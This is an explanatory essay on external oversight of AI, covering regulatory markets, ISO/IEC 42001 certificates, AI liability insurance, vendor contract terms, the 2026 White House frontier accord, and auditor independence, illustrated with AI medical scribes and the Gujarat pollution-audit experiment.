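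For the bank that uses AI to copy account numbers from letters, government might set a limit of one misdirected payment per 5,000 letters. The bank would have to hire a licensed private regulator, and could choose between one that samples its transactions automatically every night and one that sends human inspectors. The regulator could set detailed requirements and penalise the bank for breaking them. Government would audit the private regulators and could withdraw the licence of any whose clients missed the target.

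Under this arrangement, a public body can set an actual accuracy rule. For example, Hadfield and Clark suggest that government could set a target for how often a bank approves fraudulent transactions. They also allow vaguer targets, such as a "reasonably low incidence of accidents" for self-driving vehicles, which would leave the private regulator to decide what is reasonable.

Banks that can choose among private regulators might prefer the most lenient one. Government can prevent them from benefiting from lenient oversight only if it measures results itself, and a government able to do that could also regulate the banks directly. Private regulators would still greatly reduce the amount it has to measure. Suppose 5,000 clinics use AI scribes and government wants 300 notes without serious errors as evidence that the serious error rate is below 1%. Testing every clinic would take 1.5 million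 notes. If five private regulators oversaw 1,000 clinics each, government could test each regulator with 300 notes drawn from all its clients, or 1,500 notes in total.

An average can hide clients with dangerous error rates, though. If 20 of a regulator's 1,000 clinics had serious errors in 20% of their drafts and the others had them in 0.3%, the average would be about 0.7%, within the limit. Government would therefore also have to investigate the worst clinics separately. The approach suits misdirected payments better than clinical notes, because a bank can establish whether money went to the wrong account, while reviewers of notes often disagree about what counts as an error.

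Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't work everywhere. Clark works at Anthropic, which regulators in these markets might oversee, but the proposal would give the company less freedom than the voluntary commitments it has signed.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

A hospital can already pay for an outside check on whether its AI management system meets ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. The standard applies to organisations that develop AI and to those that only use it. It requires them to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit themselves and correct the problems they find.

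Certificates are issued by certification companies, not by the standards bodies. The hospital chooses and pays the company, whose auditors first review the hospital's documents and then check whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. If the auditors find a serious gap, the hospital must fix it to get or keep the certificate. A hospital that loses its certificate can keep using the same AI tools unless a law or contract requires certification.

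The auditors check whether the hospital has defined how it will test its AI tools, but the standard doesn't require the tools to achieve any particular result. One hospital could stop using a scribe if 1% of drafts contain a serious error, and another only if 10% do, and both could be certified. The auditors might criticise the second hospital if its limit contradicted its own risk assessment, but they wouldn't compare 300 notes with recordings to find out how often the scribe is wrong.

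A certificate may also cover only part of a company. A vendor could have one for the department that develops its billing software and still put the logo on a brochure for its scribe. A buyer should read the scope printed on the certificate and ask separately for the scribe's test results. The chemical industry's experience with certified management systems is another reason for caution. After independent audits began, members' emissions didn't fall significantly relative to those of other plants.

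### What insurers cover

Insurers have a financial reason to care about AI error rates because they pay for some of the errors. Some have sought to exclude AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related liabilities. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusions.

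A claim over a wrong dose would usually fall under a clinic's malpractice policy, so the clinic has to check that policy's wording as well. If neither policy covers AI errors, the clinic has more reason to prevent them, but an injured patient may get nothing if the clinic can't pay.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began to offer policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla assesses a model before insuring it. In its example, a policy could pay out if a chatbot that had given correct information 95% of the time fell to 85%. The insurer and its customer therefore agree on a measured level of performance, which few AI laws require. But the policy insures against deterioration, so a chatbot that was right 85% of the time from the start would not breach the agreed level.

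AIUC, an American start-up that launched in 2025, publishes a standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It also offers insurance linked to certification against that standard. This gives AIUC a reason to make the certification tests strict, because weak tests would lead to more claims. But it also needs customers, and a young company may accept more risk to get them.

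Even a strict insurer cares more about claims than about harm. Suppose the clinic signs 24,000 notes a year, and 120 of them contain a serious error that causes $2,000 of harm on average. If patients recover only a fifth of the $240,000 total through claims, the insurer expects to pay $48,000. A new safeguard that halved the errors would prevent $120,000 of harm but save the insurer only $24,000. If the safeguard cost $50,000, it would prevent more harm than it cost, but neither the clinic nor its insurer would have a financial reason to pay for it.

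Insurance corrects only one of the two weaknesses of liability in Shavell's model. It pays for harm that a company couldn't pay for itself, but it doesn't help when victims never sue.

### Performance terms in a purchase contract

A deployer can refuse to buy a product unless the vendor accepts the deployer's standard. Vendors' usual terms give deployers much less protection. A March 2025 article on Stanford Law School's website cited data from TermScout, a contract analysis company, showing that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability.

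Public buyers have begun to ask more of AI suppliers. Model clauses for European public bodies that buy high-risk AI, updated in March 2025, require the supplier to provide an appropriate level of accuracy and leave the parties to fill in the figures. In April 2025 the White House budget office told US federal agencies to use performance-based methods when they buy AI and to ensure they can monitor it afterwards. Neither document sets an error rate, but a court can enforce a figure written into a contract.

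The clinic could put its six-month check into the contract. If reviewers found serious errors in seven or more of 600 notes, the vendor would refund the fees for that period and the clinic could leave without penalty. A good scribe would rarely fail this check by chance, so a vendor that trusts its product has little reason to refuse the clause, and a refusal is a warning to the clinic.

The contract also has to specify who counts the errors. A vendor that used its own AI grader might miss most omissions. The right to end the contract probably matters more than the refund, because a few thousand dollars won't compensate a patient, while losing customers may persuade the vendor to fix the product. A large hospital group could demand such terms, but a two-doctor clinic may have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

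### The White House accord

The most capable AI developers have agreed to outside checks of a different kind. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Each agreed to four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes:

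1. Internal controls monitor what models can do during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditors.

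The accord is more specific than the White House commitments of 2023, but it sets no level of safety that a company's controls must achieve. The auditor checks only whether the controls work as the company intended. A company with modest controls that work properly could therefore pass, and could do better than one with ambitious controls that sometimes fail.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The accord itself imposes no fines and gives no one the power to block a model. A company that broke its promise might be embarrassed, and the FTC could perhaps use its ordinary powers against deception if the company had misled customers.

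It also had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement on what they agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for the controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance.

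Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies are also due to hire their auditors a month before the standards must be in place. This may be sensible, since auditors need time to prepare, but an auditor who helps a company write its standard would later be judging some of its own work.

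### The standards body that AI companies are planning

Under the accord, each company can write a different standard. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that would write common standards. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 proposed an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release. Hassabis expected the industry to provide most of the funding, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026).

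Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe FINRA in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* as an industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. Firms that sell securities to the public generally must join. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, and FINRA can fine its members or expel them. FINRA is therefore close to enforced self-regulation for a whole industry.

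Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight of their planned standards body, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised Trump against a standards body (Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, covers the disagreement). In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. It does not appear to have started work by early December.

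According to a Chinese-language account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), the safety body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier promises and accredit auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it would test models itself, and some thought the federal centre that already tests models lacked the resources for the work. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations.

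The planners have not said what the body could do to a company that failed to meet the standards. FINRA can put a brokerage firm out of business by expelling it, because the law requires membership. But an AI developer could leave a voluntary body and keep selling its models.

According to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), an accredited American committee is also writing a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI, and the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI developers, supports it. This process is slower but more open, because ANSI requires the American standards developers it accredits to let affected parties take part and to prevent any one interest from dominating. Companies could still ignore the finished standard unless a law or contract required it.

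### Expertise, speed and the interests of the largest companies

Supporters of these arrangements argue that developers understand their models better than any agency does. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standard-setting and auditing, which would be better than a regulator under White House control. Such a regulator could change its standards with each president. An independent auditor offers some protection against that, provided the companies can't easily replace it.

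The companies can also act faster than legislators. If they meet the December deadline, they will have hired auditors about three months after signing the accord. The US Congress has debated AI safety for much longer without passing a general law. Writing for the Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" but said it left questions unanswered.

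Voluntary practice might also become law later. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes helping developers to establish practices that could inform formal standards, without trying to make them compulsory. The chemical industry's codes covered many things that legislators later required of everyone. But Congress may not legislate if it concludes that the companies have dealt with the problem. Some of the companies have already asked for more than they have agreed to. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), which compares their proposals, notes that Anthropic wants a government agency with the power to block a dangerous model.

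Critics doubt that companies will put the public first when safety is expensive. Senator Bernie Sanders called for binding international rules, and Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, stresses the need to ensure that AI companies make decisions in the public interest. Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing harm requires legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. A standards body that the largest developers fund and run would be captured from the start, in that they would have no independent regulator to win over.

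Smaller companies worry that their larger competitors will write safety rules that favour themselves. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Audits and tests cost roughly the same for each model, so they are a heavier burden on a company with few customers. A $5 million audit would take 0.01% of annual sales from a developer that sells $50 billion a year, and 5% from one that sells $100 million. That burden is a reason to keep larger competitors from writing the rules alone, though not to exempt a small developer whose model is just as dangerous. Testing only models above a certain level of capability would spare most small companies, if an independent body set that level.

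### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor. A similar arrangement produced unreliable pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to be audited every year by a private firm that they chose and paid. Esther Duflo and three other economists, who ran an experiment there, reported in 2013 that auditors found only 7% of plants above the legal limit for particulate pollution, while independent measurements showed that 59% exceeded it.

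In an experiment with some 470 plants, researchers assigned auditors at random for about half of the plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid these auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80% less likely than those at the other plants to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited went on to reduce their pollution. Because the researchers made the changes together, the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone.

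AI developers disagree about how outsiders should check the standards that companies write themselves. Pielemeier and colleagues found that Anthropic gave the most detail on keeping assessors independent and proposed assigning them at random. Google proposed that established firms audit companies annually, focusing at first on whether each company had followed its own stated process. OpenAI wanted every state AI law to require independent audits, while Meta's main policy statement didn't mention external audits.

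Gujarat's auditors also had a numerical legal limit to check against, which the accord's auditors lack. A false report was easy to recognise when somebody repeated the measurement. An auditor who wrongly decides that a developer's controls are "operating as intended" is much harder to catch, regardless of how the developer chose and paid that auditor. Random assignment would therefore work better if the companies also had to report results that someone else could check, such as how often their monitoring detects a planted attack.

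None of the frontier arrangements would show a clinic whether its AI scribe is accurate. The accord's controls concern attacks, weapons and models that enter systems they shouldn't, so a model could pass every audit while leaving allergies out of clinical notes. Duball observes that deployers face no new federal rules, although lawsuits are a growing risk for businesses.

Deployers could still use the Gujarat method. Twenty small clinics that use the same scribe, with the same version and settings, could pay into a common fund and choose a qualified tester at random. The longer test of 775 notes would then take less than ten hours of reviewing per clinic. Each clinic would still have to check any group of patients that the others rarely see. If all 20 contracts let the clinics leave after a failed test, the vendor could lose 20 customers at once.
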